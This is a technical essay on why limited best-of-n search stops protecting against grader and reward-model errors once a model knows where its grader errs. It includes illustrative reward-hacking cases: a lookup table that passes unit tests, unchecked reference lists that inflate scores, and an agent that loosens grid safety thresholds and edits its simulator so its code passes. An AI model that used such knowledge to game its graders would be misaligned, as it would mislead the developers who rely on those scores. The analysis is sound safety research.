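# AI models that understand their graders, and why limited search then stops being a safeguard

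## The argument that limited search will not find a grader's worst errors

Developers train and test AI models by scoring their outputs. A grader is whatever does the scoring, whether a test suite, a human rater, an evaluation script, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict human preferences. The grader stands in for a judgement that would be impractical to make every time. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of optimising such stand-ins gives the examples of judging helpfulness and factual accuracy. Judging either properly requires a person to check carefully, so OpenAI trains a reward model and optimises its predictions instead.

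Graders make mistakes. Write V for the true value of an output and U for the score that the grader gives it, the proxy score. The difference between them is the proxy error X, so that

U = V + X.

The proxy error X is positive when the grader overrates an output and negative when it underrates one. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists test scores as a proxy for education, alongside step counts for health and citation counts for research. If a pupil whose knowledge merits 60 marks gets 65 in a school exam, the proxy error is 5, which does little harm. But if the exam repeats last year's questions, a pupil who has memorised the model answers may score 95 with knowledge worth 30. The scripts that such a pupil could hand in form a blind spot, a set of outputs that the grader scores far above their true value.

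Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that counts the days between two dates, and grades it with twenty unit tests, each of which runs the code on a fixed input and compares the result with the right answer. Let V be the share of all possible date pairs that the function gets right, and U the share of the twenty tests that it passes. The grader's error is U − V. An honest attempt that mishandles a few leap years might pass every test with V at 0.97, an error of 0.03. A function that contains only a lookup table of the twenty expected answers also passes every test, because the tests can't detect lookup tables, but its V is close to zero and its error is close to 1.

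A model's policy is its probability distribution over outputs, given an input. An ordinary coding model asked for the date function would presumably put nearly all its probability on honest attempts, good and bad, and very little on lookup tables.

### The worry about strong optimisation

Anyone who looks for outputs with a high U will tend to find outputs with a high X. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. When many bidders each bid an unbiased estimate of an item's worth, the winner probably guessed too high. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that the highest-scoring solution tends to sit at an extreme edge of the space of solutions, where it no longer resembles what the designer had in mind. Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, learned from pictures of smiling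 people. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful system would fill the reachable universe with molecule-sized smiley faces, because the smallest faces allow the largest number of them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that in present-day training, the objective developers specify is usually a proxy for their intent, and that under strong enough optimisation true value can fall while the score keeps rising.

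Arguments about extreme solutions concern powerful search. *Edge instantiation* acknowledges that the problem is much less severe for less advanced agents, which search a smaller space of solutions. The article doubts that designers can build restraint into a powerful agent, since an agent instructed to settle for a good-enough score may still contain a stage that ranks candidates and prefers the extreme one. According to the bounded-search objection, a system whose search budget lets it examine only a few candidates will not reach the extreme proxy errors on which these arguments rely. The objection therefore does not require designers to build in restraint of that kind.

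### The premises

The simplest kind of search to reason about is best-of-n: draw n outputs from a fixed policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define the n outputs as independent draws from the same reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how developers train models on human preferences, describes the method as a Monte Carlo search, that is, a search by random sampling. For best-of-n the objection has four premises:

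1. The candidates are random draws from an ordinary policy.
2. The policy makes these draws in ignorance of the error. Nothing about how it produces candidates depends on where the grader goes wrong.
3. Large errors are rare under this policy, and the tail of the error is thin: each further step up in error is much rarer than the step before.
4. The number of draws is modest.

If all four hold, the search seldom reaches a large error.

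The ignorance premise is about how the policy proposes candidates, not how the search chooses among them. Best-of-n uses the grader to make its final choice, which leans towards outputs the grader overrates, but it can only choose from what the policy proposed. Search is called blind when the policy proposes candidates without information about where the grader errs.

In practice, searches often sample only a modest number of answers, as the argument assumes. OpenAI reports that in WebGPT, a system that browses the web to answer questions, best-of-64 beat its reinforcement-learning model and even best-of-4 gave a significant boost. Beirami and colleagues treat sample counts below 1,000 as the range of general interest. The argument also assumes that the grader's errors have a thin tail, meaning that very large errors are rare. How thin the tail is depends on the grader, and if it is heavy,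 the argument fails even if its other premises hold. The usual starting point is the normal distribution, which has a thin tail.

### What a thousand draws buy

Suppose that the proxy errors of an ordinary policy's outputs, measured in standard deviations, are normally distributed with mean zero. How large is the largest error among n independent draws?

Let Φ(t) be the probability that a single draw falls below t. All n draws fall below t with probability Φ(t)ⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for t gives the median of the largest draw. Chen and Tyler (1999) found that replacing one half with 0.5264 gives a close approximation to the mean:

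expected largest draw ≈ Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)).

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares a dozen ways to compute this number, finds that the approximation is about 0.02 standard deviations too low on average. With that correction, the expected largest error is about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for 1,000,000. Going from a thousand draws to a million takes a thousand times as much work and raises it by about 1.6 standard deviations. Even with ten billion draws, it is only about 6.4.

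The returns shrink because, in a normal distribution, each further standard deviation multiplies the number of draws needed by a larger factor. About one draw in 740 is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 32,000 is more than 4 above it, so going from 3 to 4 takes about 43 times as many draws. Going from 5 to 6 takes about 290 times as many. The expected maximum of n draws is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, a bound that grows even more slowly than the logarithm of n.

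Luck makes little difference to the size of the largest error that a limited search finds. Grossmann calculates that the largest of 1,000 standard normal draws lies between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95 per cent of cases. The chance of finding an error of 6 standard deviations in 1,000 draws is about one in a million.

These figures overstate the error in the output that best-of-n selects, because the search picks the output with the highest U, which need not have the highest X. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* uses an example in which V and X are independent normal variables, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score U then has a standard deviation of √2, and on average half of any high score is value and half is error. Best-of-1,000 selects an output with a score of about 4.6, of which 2.3 is value and 2.3 is error. The grader overrates this output considerably, but it is still far better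 than a typical draw.

That favorable split depends on the error being no more spread out than the true value. If the errors spread three times as widely, the winner of 1,000 draws has a true value only about 1.0 above average and an error of about 9.2, both in units of the spread of true value. A thin tail is therefore not enough to support the objection. An error of only three standard deviations is reassuring only if one standard deviation of the grader's error is small in terms of what the user cares about.

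Moderate overrating appears even in limited search. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, with a verifier to score the candidate actions. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured those whose predicted scores were too high. At 75 candidates, picking at random with odds that rise with the score gave better outcomes than picking the top scorer, though the paper calls the gain modest. This result is consistent with the bounded-search objection, which concerns extreme errors and does not promise that the winner's score is accurate. But the objection does not show that best-of-n with small n is free of reward hacking.

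### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Researchers often measure search by how far it shifts the distribution of outputs, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they divide an output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the outputs of the new policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and identical policies are 0 nats apart. OpenAI's post describes the divergence as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place, and gives its value for a special case in which someone draws from the old policy until an output lands in a chosen set. The divergence is then the negative logarithm of the set's probability under the old policy. If the set holds one output in a thousand, this is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

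Best-of-n resembles picking from the top 1/n of the distribution, so one might guess a divergence of ln n. The standard formula is slightly lower:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by ranking outputs by their proxy scores. Let u be the fraction of the base policy's draws that score lower than a given output. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all rank below it. This density is also the ratio of an output's probability under best-of-n sampling to its probability under the base policy. The average of ln u for the best draw is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the ratio is ln n − (n − 1)/n. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the formula from this density, along with the probability that the best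 of n draws outscores a single fresh draw, which is n/(n + 1).

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n is, the best-of-n policy can at most give the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. *BoNBoN Alignment* argues that language models come close to this because they spread their probability over an enormous number of possible responses.

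The third column of the table shows the error in the winning output when value and error are independent and have the same spread.

| Draws (n) | Expected largest error among the draws (SD) | Expected error of the winner (SD) | KL from the base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 12.8 |

OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarisation, it could typically use reinforcement learning to push a model about 10 nats from its starting point before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 draws to get that far. The 10-nat figure comes from the period of GPT-3 and from particular reward models, and OpenAI warns that not all nats are equal, so it is not a general safety limit. It may explain why best-of-64, at about 3.2 nats, looked safe.

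The derivation also yields a version of the objection that doesn't need a normal distribution. The ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n, so best-of-n cannot make any output or set of outputs more than n times as probable as it was under the base policy. If a blind spot has probability p under that policy, the search returns something from it with probability at most np. For a blind spot of one in a million and 100 draws, that is at most one in 10,000. This seems to be the most robust form of the argument, because it makes no assumption about how large the errors inside the blind spot are. It does require n to be small compared with 1/p. With p at one in a thousand and 1,000 draws, the chance that at least one candidate lands in the blind spot is 63 per cent, and that candidate will usually win because its score is greatly inflated.

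### A theorem in the same spirit

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize the idea that limited capability can be protective in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy reward for outcomes, and the agent learns how its environment works, then follows the plan that earns the most proxy reward. They show that, under further assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent will produce bad outcomes unless the proxy carries a prohibitive amount of information about the true reward. Random or simple behaviour is safe in their setting.

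They illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. An agent that acted at random would have trouble getting even one code change accepted. A very competent agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces the number of outages, and then modify the simulator so that its code still passes.

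Their "Goldilocks' Law" concerns the region in between. Let P₀ be an even mixture of the plans that look best, on average, to someone who knows nothing about the particular environment or the true reward. The agent chooses a distribution P over plans to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

Here λ stands for optimisation pressure, and a small λ keeps the agent close to P₀. The theorem shows that even a poor proxy can be better than none if the agent is limited in the right way. For any positive amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that carries at most that much information about the true reward, and a λ above zero at which the agent achieves more true reward, on average, than the best uninformed plan.

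The theorem requires that the sets of plans and outcomes be finite. It also requires some chance that the plans in P₀ differ in true worth, since otherwise no proxy could favor better plans. It shows only that a suitable proxy and a suitable λ exist. Marklund and colleagues prove this by constructing a proxy, a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus independent normal noise. As λ rises from zero, true reward at first rises too, at a rate proportional to the expected variance in true worth among the starting plans. A designer with a particular reward model cannot tell from the theorem whether that model behaves like the constructed proxy or at what pressure the gains would stop.

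The theorem therefore supports the objection only in part. It shows that light pressure on an imperfect grader can produce real value, but not how rarely a search hits a blind spot. Its agent also knows the proxy and the environment, so it does not draw blindly, and the only limit is on how far it may move from P₀. A small push towards the proxy is, on average, a push towards true reward because the noise is unrelated to the true reward or the environment.

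Best-of-n also relies on a lack of connection, in this case between the grader's errors and the candidates the policy proposes. The 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 draws and the ceiling of np both describe a policy that lands on errors by accident. Suppose that one in a million of a model's answers to the date question is a lookup table. Blind search would then need about a million draws to find one. With the same grader, a model that has seen the twenty tests and understands that the grader checks only whether they pass could write a lookup table on its first attempt, if it set out to. A small n therefore limits the error only while the policy doesn't know where its grader errs, and that assumption is in doubt once models understand how their graders work.

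## Three independence assumptions and which of them an informed model breaks

"Independent draws" can mean at least three things:

1. Separate draws. Given the policy, the content of one candidate has no influence on the content of another.
2. Blindness. The policy does not depend on where the grader errs.
3. Unrelated errors. Across the policy's outputs, the proxy error X is statistically independent of the true value V.

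Separate draws and blindness are different properties, but they are easy to confuse because best-of-n from an ordinary model has both. An invented example shows the difference. A model answers a factual question and a reward model scores the answer. Answers come in four qualities, worth 10, 20, 30 or 40 points, and each may or may not end with a list of references. The list adds nothing to the true value, but the flawed grader gives 50 extra points to any answer with a list, without checking the references. That makes eight possible outputs. The last three columns show how often three different policies produce each of them.

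| Output | List? | V | X | U | Ordinary | Informed | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 10 | 0 | 10 | 24% | 1% | 0% |
| B | no | 20 | 0 | 20 | 24% | 1% | 0% |
| C | no | 30 | 0 | 30 | 24% | 1% | 25% |
| D | no | 40 | 0 | 40 | 24% | 1% | 25% |
| E | yes | 10 | 50 | 60 | 1% | 24% | 25% |
| F | yes | 20 | 50 | 70 | 1% | 24% | 25% |
| G | yes | 30 | 50 | 80 | 1% | 24% | 0% |
| H | yes | 40 | 50 | 90 | 1% | 24% | 0% |

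The ordinary model has never come across the grader and rarely adds a list. The informed model knows about the flaw and adds a list almost every time. The selective model also knows, but adds a list only when its answer is weak.

### Separate draws survive knowledge of the grader

Knowledge of the grader changes what each sample is likely to contain, but it does not make the samples depend on each other. If someone samples the informed model four times, with a blank context each time, the chance that all four answers are output H is 0.24⁴, as independence requires. A statistician could test thousands of such samples from any of the three models and find no dependence.

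The draws are independent only if the policy is known. A developer who thinks she is equally likely to be sampling the ordinary or the informed model should give the first answer a 50 per cent chance of containing a list. If it does contain one, she should raise that probability to about 92 per cent for the next answer, because the first is evidence about which model she has.

Attempts are no longer independent when a model reasons from one to the next, but this need not weaken the bounded-search objection. A model that writes four answers in a single context might avoid repeating itself, so that each answer depends on the earlier ones. If each of n attempts, taken alone, has probability p of hitting a blind spot, the chance that at least one hits it can't exceed the sum of those probabilities, np, however the attempts depend on each other. For four attempts at 4 per cent each, the ceiling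 is 16 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent if the attempts are fully independent.

If the model sees its scores, however, it can compare the 30 for output C with the 80 for output G, work out how many points the list adds, and put one in every later attempt. The chance that each later attempt is overrated is then no longer 4 per cent. Blindness has failed along with separate draws, because the scores carried information about the error. The objection therefore requires blindness but not separate draws.

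### What blindness requires

A high rate of overrated answers does not prove that a model knows its grader. A model trained mostly on encyclopedia articles might add reference lists to nearly everything out of habit, and that habit might match the grader's flaw by chance. The objection would then fail for another reason, because large errors would not be rare under the model's policy. Changing the grader can separate habit from knowledge. Suppose the developer repairs the flaw, so that lists earn nothing, and the informed model learns of the repair. The informed model will change its policy if it added its lists because of the flaw, while the habitual model will go on as before.

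Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, draw this line formally, though for true reward and not for proxy error. In their model, each possible response has a reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A "reward-blind" policy may take into account which responses suit the prompt, but its choice is independent of the rewards, so it earns μ on average however it chooses. An informed policy first sees M comparisons between pairs of responses. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain over μ is at most

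σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is its KL divergence from the blind policy and p is the probability that a given response suits the prompt. With no comparisons the bound is zero, so moving further from the blind policy gains nothing for a policy that has learned nothing. The algebra would be the same if the quantity were proxy error and the policy had information about that.

### Errors that depend on true value

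Whether the error X is independent of the value V depends on the policy as well as the grader, because the policy determines the distribution of answers. At every level of quality, one answer in 25 contains a list under the ordinary policy, and 24 in 25 do under the informed policy, so X is independent of V in both cases. The two are dependent only under the selective policy, because all its overrated answers are poor ones.

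For each policy, the average true value of a single draw is 25. The results of best-of-4 are very different.

| Policy | Separate draws | Blindness | Unrelated errors | Average error of one draw | Average V of the best-of-4 winner | Average error of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | holds | holds | holds | 2 | 34.5 | 7.5 |
| Informed | holds | fails | holds | 48 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
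| Selective | holds | fails | fails | 25 | 18.7 | 46.9 |

The informed policy's winner is slightly better than the ordinary policy's. When nearly every candidate carries the same 50 extra points, those points no longer affect the ranking, so selection depends on quality. A developer who only wants the best of four answers loses nothing, but one who treats the score as a measure of quality, or releases any answer that scores above 50, is badly misled. With the selective policy, the winner is also worse than an answer picked at random.

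Errors can depend on value even when the model knows nothing about its grader. When the score U is the share of tests passed, as with the date function, it can't exceed 1. The error, U − V, therefore can't exceed 1 − V, so only bad outputs can have large positive errors.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an even smaller example. A generator produces three outputs with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 per cent. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Score and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88 under the generator's own distribution, so the reward model would look like a good grader. Yet the rare third output has the highest score and the lowest acceptability. Blind best-of-4 returns it about 8 per cent of the time, and blind best-of-100 about 87 per cent.

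### What independence buys

The best-known theorems in this area concern unrelated errors, and they show that a great deal depends on the tail of the error. The distribution of an error X is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. In symbols, e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. An error with P(X > x) = 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, since doubling x makes the probability only eight times smaller.

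*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a policy that maximises the expected proxy score minus a penalty, β times its KL divergence from a base policy. Developers commonly use such a penalty in training on human feedback. If the true value V and the grader's error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, then the optimal policy's expected true value grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero. More optimisation therefore keeps increasing the expected true value, even though the grader still overrates the outputs.

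With heavy-tailed error the penalty gives no such protection. There are policies with an arbitrarily high expected score whose divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs them by moving a little probability onto extreme outputs. For example, if the error X has P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x of at least 1, the base policy produces errors above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. Raising this to once in a hundred adds about 15 to the average error and about 0.15 nats to the divergence. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs instead also adds about 15 to the average error, but only 0.0003 nats to the divergence. If true value is light-tailed, so small a divergence can hardly change its average. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, in which the score rises but the true value barely changes, catastrophic Goodhart.

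This part of the argument does not need independence. It shows only that such policies exist, and the paper notes that training may not reach one. The divergence also does not measure how hard the extreme outputs are to find. A blind search would need about a billion draws to find a single error above 1,000, no matter how few nats of divergence a policy needs to produce such errors regularly.

Kwa and colleagues also model optimisation as keeping only outputs whose score is at least some threshold t. In this model, the heavy-tailed case does require independence. If the error is independent of V and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the average true value of the surviving outputs returns to the base average as t rises. If the error is independent and its tail is sufficiently light, that average grows without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the forum post that grew into the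 paper, adds that under independence such a filter never leaves the developer worse off than a random draw, because an output with a higher V needs less error to pass, so passing can't be evidence of a low V. The selective policy did worse than random because its error was not independent of V.

The post describes independence as a really strong assumption that real cases will probably violate. For example, ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are harder to evaluate, so the errors in evaluating them vary more too.

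### What happens when errors depend on value

The independence assumption can't be weakened to require only that the grader be right on average at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues show this with an example in a footnote. Let the true value V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the grader's error be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This grader is unbiased at every level of V and makes no errors on the best outputs.

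As the threshold t rises, nearly all of the outputs that pass it come from the middle range, because a large error there is far more likely than an enormous V. Average true value therefore levels off. The footnote gives its limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because outputs near the top of the middle range need slightly less error to pass. The gain is bounded either way, so the conclusion still holds. Removing the grader's errors on the best outputs makes optimisation less useful: at a threshold of 10, the average true value is about 0.6, compared with about 2.1 if the error had the same spread of 2 for every output.

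Kwa and colleagues use dependence to explain a puzzle in their own evidence. Earlier experiments had found that strong optimisation of small reward models lowers true value, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. They examined the scores of two open reward models. Scores from the smaller one, based on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, looked approximately normal on random strings of tokens. Scores from the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, were ambiguous on random tokens but looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so they attribute the harm to dependence, since policies optimised for high error may activate features that people dislike. They concede that a better search might still find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments had them. Their explanation is plausible,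 but they do not test it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence and work out two cases. In their light-tailed case, V and X are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. As the threshold t rises, the average true value of the outputs above it approaches

t·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If V varies more than X (a > b), the fraction is positive, so true value keeps rising with the threshold whatever the covariance. With a = 4 and b = 1, raising the threshold by one point adds about 0.8 points of value when c = 0, about 0.71 when c = 1 and a full point when c = −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. The correlation between score and value among the top scorers goes to zero, but value keeps improving.

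The claim that dependence changes little therefore holds only under two conditions. First, V must vary more than X. When X varies more, as with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the same formula gives −0.25, so each extra point of threshold lowers true value by a quarter of a point. Second, V and X must be jointly normal, which they are not in the footnote example. Reducing the error in that example to a standard deviation of 1.2 brings its overall variance just below that of V, but true value still levels off at 1.

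In their heavy-tailed case, V is exponential with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when V is small. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the outputs that pass falls towards zero, the lowest possible value. If the errors were independent of V, it would return to 1. The fall is faster with a lighter tail because, under this particular coupling, a lighter tail ties any given large error to a smaller V. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, the limiting formula gives an average of 0.01 when the error's density falls as 1/x³, and 0.001 when it falls as 1/x⁴. This single worked example does not establish a general law about heavy tails.

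An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), shows how much harm can result when a grader's errors depend on true value. In its example, the errors have mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but their tail is heavier for worse outputs. As selection tightens, the average true value of the selected outputs goes to minus infinity. Checking the grader's average error and its spread at each level of quality would not reveal the problem.

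### Why these theorems do not settle the case of an informed model

Each of these results starts with a joint distribution of V and X and describes what happens as optimisation for the score gets stronger. A model that learns about its grader changes that starting distribution. In the example, the informed policy's errors are bounded and unrelated to value, and selection raises true value, much as the reassuring theorems predict. But 96 per cent of its outputs were overrated by 50 points before any selection, which no theorem about filtering a given set of outputs can rule out.

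The same problem affects the measurements of tails. The 16,000 texts show how often Llama 7B-chat gets an extreme score from Starling by chance, not how often a model that knew Starling's weaknesses would get one. Kwa and colleagues also ran a search that was not blind, using an attack that adjusts tokens to raise the reward. After 1,000 steps, the best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs, and was so unnatural that producing it 1 per cent of the time would take 13 nats. This is some evidence that enormous scores were hard to reach on that reward model. It is weaker evidence about a model that writes fluent text, which could exploit flaws such as a preference for references with far fewer nats.

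Majka and El-Mhamdi drop independence between V and X, but this doesn't drop blindness either. They say they have considered only settings with no adversarial player. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes a related objection, using the example of an expert who judges research proposals. The expert's ordinary mistakes may resemble noise, but a proposal full of clever manipulation would completely break the link between rating and quality. One could still apply the theorems to the resulting distribution, but would first have to know what an informed model proposes. Most of the theorems also describe a limit of ever stronger optimisation, so they don't show how much can go wrong in the four or sixty-four draws that the bounded-search objection is about.

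### Which kind of Goodhart effect this is

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy destroys its connection with the goal. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. In the extremal kind, selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, the person using the measure intervenes in a way that changes the relationship, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them. In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own goals acts on its knowledge of what the measure rewards.

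Blind draws with unrelated errors produce regressional Goodhart. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls this by far the most benign of the four kinds and advises choosing the option with the highest score anyway. But a blind search can also happen to hit a lookup table, and that result looks more like extremal Goodhart.

An informed policy resembles the agent in the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version of Campbell's law, the regulator's measure is the goal plus an error X. An agent that has seen the measure favours states that suit it and in which X is high. Even weak pressure from the agent can then divert the regulator's later selection towards the agent's ends. Best-of-n has the same two stages, proposal and selection. Their cobra effect is perhaps closer to training, because the incentive itself gives the agent a stake in the measure,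 as reward does. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The fit is imperfect, because the adversarial kind presupposes an agent with different goals, and blindness can fail without one. Training might leave a model with a habit of adding references, without any goal, because the grader rewarded it. A model might also know about the flaw and leave it alone, or use what it knows to avoid answers that the grader would overrate. Blindness concerns only whether information about the errors shapes the policy, while "adversarial" also implies that the policy exploits them. The adversarial kind also overlaps with the other three, since Manheim and Garrabrant describe agents who produce their effect through regressional, extremal or causal failures.

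*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends countering regressional error with a second proxy whose error is independent of the first's, such as a held-out set of tests, to estimate the true value of whatever the first proxy picked. This helps against an informed model only if the model doesn't also know the second proxy's weaknesses. For adversaries, the post suggests keeping the proxy secret, as a firm might keep its performance metrics from its employees, but expresses doubt that this would work on a superintelligent adversary. Secrecy is meant to keep the model from knowing the grader's errors, so it fails to the extent that the model can infer them from its training or from the task.

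## How knowledge of a grader's errors replaces random draws

A limit on search is a number of draws, so judging how much it protects against an informed model requires measuring the model's knowledge of the grader in draws too. Statisticians have studied a closely related problem, which is how far an analyst goes wrong by looking through a dataset before deciding which result to report. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2016) describes two such analysts. Alice has data on 1,000 people in a weight-loss study. She computes how strongly the activity of each of 2,000 genes correlates with weight change, and reports the gene with the highest correlation. That correlation will tend to shrink when somebody repeats the study, because Alice picked it partly for its noise. Bob explores the same data more freely. He looks at averages, decides which two time points to compare,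 drops half of the genes, and then picks the highest correlation.

Standard corrections exist for Alice's 2,000 comparisons. They are hard to apply to Bob's analysis because each step depended on what he had seen before. Russo and Zou therefore measure information instead of counting comparisons. An informed model resembles Bob because its knowledge of the grader's errors may have shaped its answer, even if it writes only one.

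### The bound

Suppose there are m items, and item i has a random error Xᵢ with mean μᵢ. Some procedure selects one item, T, by any method at all. Russo and Zou's Proposition 3.1 states that if each Xᵢ − μᵢ is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, then

|E[X_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2I).

The left side is the bias, which is how far, on average, the selected item's error differs from that item's own mean error. An error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, the average of e^(λ(Xᵢ − μᵢ)) must be at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. Normal errors meet this condition, and so do errors that stay within a fixed range.

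I is the mutual information between the selection T and the full list of errors, which Russo and Zou call information usage. It is the average of ln(p/q), where p is the probability of a particular selected item and list of errors occurring together, and q is the probability that combination would have if selection and errors were independent. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely.

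Information usage counts only information that affects the model's choice. A model that has read its grader's source code but answers exactly as it would have anyway has an information usage of zero.

### Why it holds

The proof uses the fact that shifting the average of a thin-tailed quantity takes information. Let Δᵢ be the average of Xᵢ on the occasions when the procedure selects item i, minus μᵢ. The KL divergence measures how much the distribution of Xᵢ on those occasions differs from its ordinary distribution. By a standard inequality, the divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is at least the average of Z under P minus the logarithm of the average of e^Z under Q, for any quantity Z.

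Russo and Zou set Z to λ(Xᵢ − μᵢ). The sub-Gaussian condition limits the second term, so the divergence is at least λΔᵢ − λ²σ²/2. This lower bound is largest when λ = Δᵢ/σ², where it equals Δᵢ²/(2σ²). An average excess Δᵢ of 3σ therefore requires a divergence of at least 4.5 nats, and one of 6σ requires at least 18.

The mutual information I is at least the average of these divergences, weighted by how often the procedure selects each item, so the average of Δ² is at most 2σ²I. Since an average is never larger than the root mean square, the average of Δ is at most σ√(2I).

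### From no information to all of it

If the analyst chooses which result to report before seeing the data, the choice is independent of the errors, so I = 0 and there is no bias. The analyst gets the same guarantee by exploring one half of the data and computing the reported result on the other half, if the halves are independent.

At the other extreme, let the m errors be independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let the procedure always take the largest. The errors fully determine the choice, and by symmetry each item is equally likely to win. The information usage is therefore the entropy of a fair m-way choice, ln m, and the bound becomes

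σ√(2 ln m).

This is the usual upper bound on the average value of the largest of m normal draws. The true average approaches the bound as m grows, so in this case the information usage measures the bias almost exactly.

Many procedures fall between these extremes. If the analyst picks at random among the m₀ largest errors, the information usage falls to ln(m/m₀). With 1,000 items, choosing among the top ten lowers the ceiling from 3.7σ to 3.0σ. Real differences in quality also reduce information usage. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates, one of which had a true mean above zero, and always selected the largest. As they raised that mean, noise had less effect on which item was selected, and both the information usage and the bias fell. Likewise, if one answer is far better than the rest, best-of-n picks it for its quality, and the choice depends little on the grader's errors.

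### Converting nats into draws

Russo and Zou's theorem concerns data analysis, but here we apply it to graders. For each output i that a model could submit, let Xᵢ be the grader's error, and let T be the output the model submits. In a blind search over n candidates, the expected error on the submitted output, E[X_T], is at most σ√(2 ln n). If the model's choice carries K nats of information about the errors, the bound is σ√(2K). The two bounds are equal when n = e^K, so K nats of information allow as much expected error as about e^K blind draws.

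Ten bits, or 6.9 nats, correspond to about a thousand draws. Twenty nats, or 29 bits, correspond to about 5 × 10⁸ draws and a ceiling of 6.3σ. The largest of that many normal errors averages about 6.0σ, so the ceiling is only slightly too high. At one answer per second, the blind search would take about 15 years, while the informed model needs only one answer. The 29 bits would fit into four characters of ordinary computer text.

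When a developer runs best-of-n on a model that already has K nats of knowledge, the two sources add up. The final choice among n candidates can contribute at most ln n nats, so the ceiling is

σ√(2(K + ln n)).

Without knowledge of the grader's errors, best-of-64 has a ceiling of 2.9σ. With 20 nats of knowledge, the ceiling is 7.0σ, and cutting n from 64 to 1 lowers it only to 6.3σ, because a search limit controls ln n but does not change K.

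The same is true of methods that make the final selection less sensitive to the grader's errors. Differential privacy, developed to protect personal data, guarantees that changing any one record in a dataset barely alters the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) applies it to best-of-n. If the grader's errors are normally distributed under the base policy, the winner's average error approaches a finite limit as n grows, while under ordinary best-of-n it grows without bound. But this result assumes that the grader's errors average zero across the base policy's candidates. It limits the error that selection adds, and a model that aims at known errors does so while generating candidates, before selection begins.

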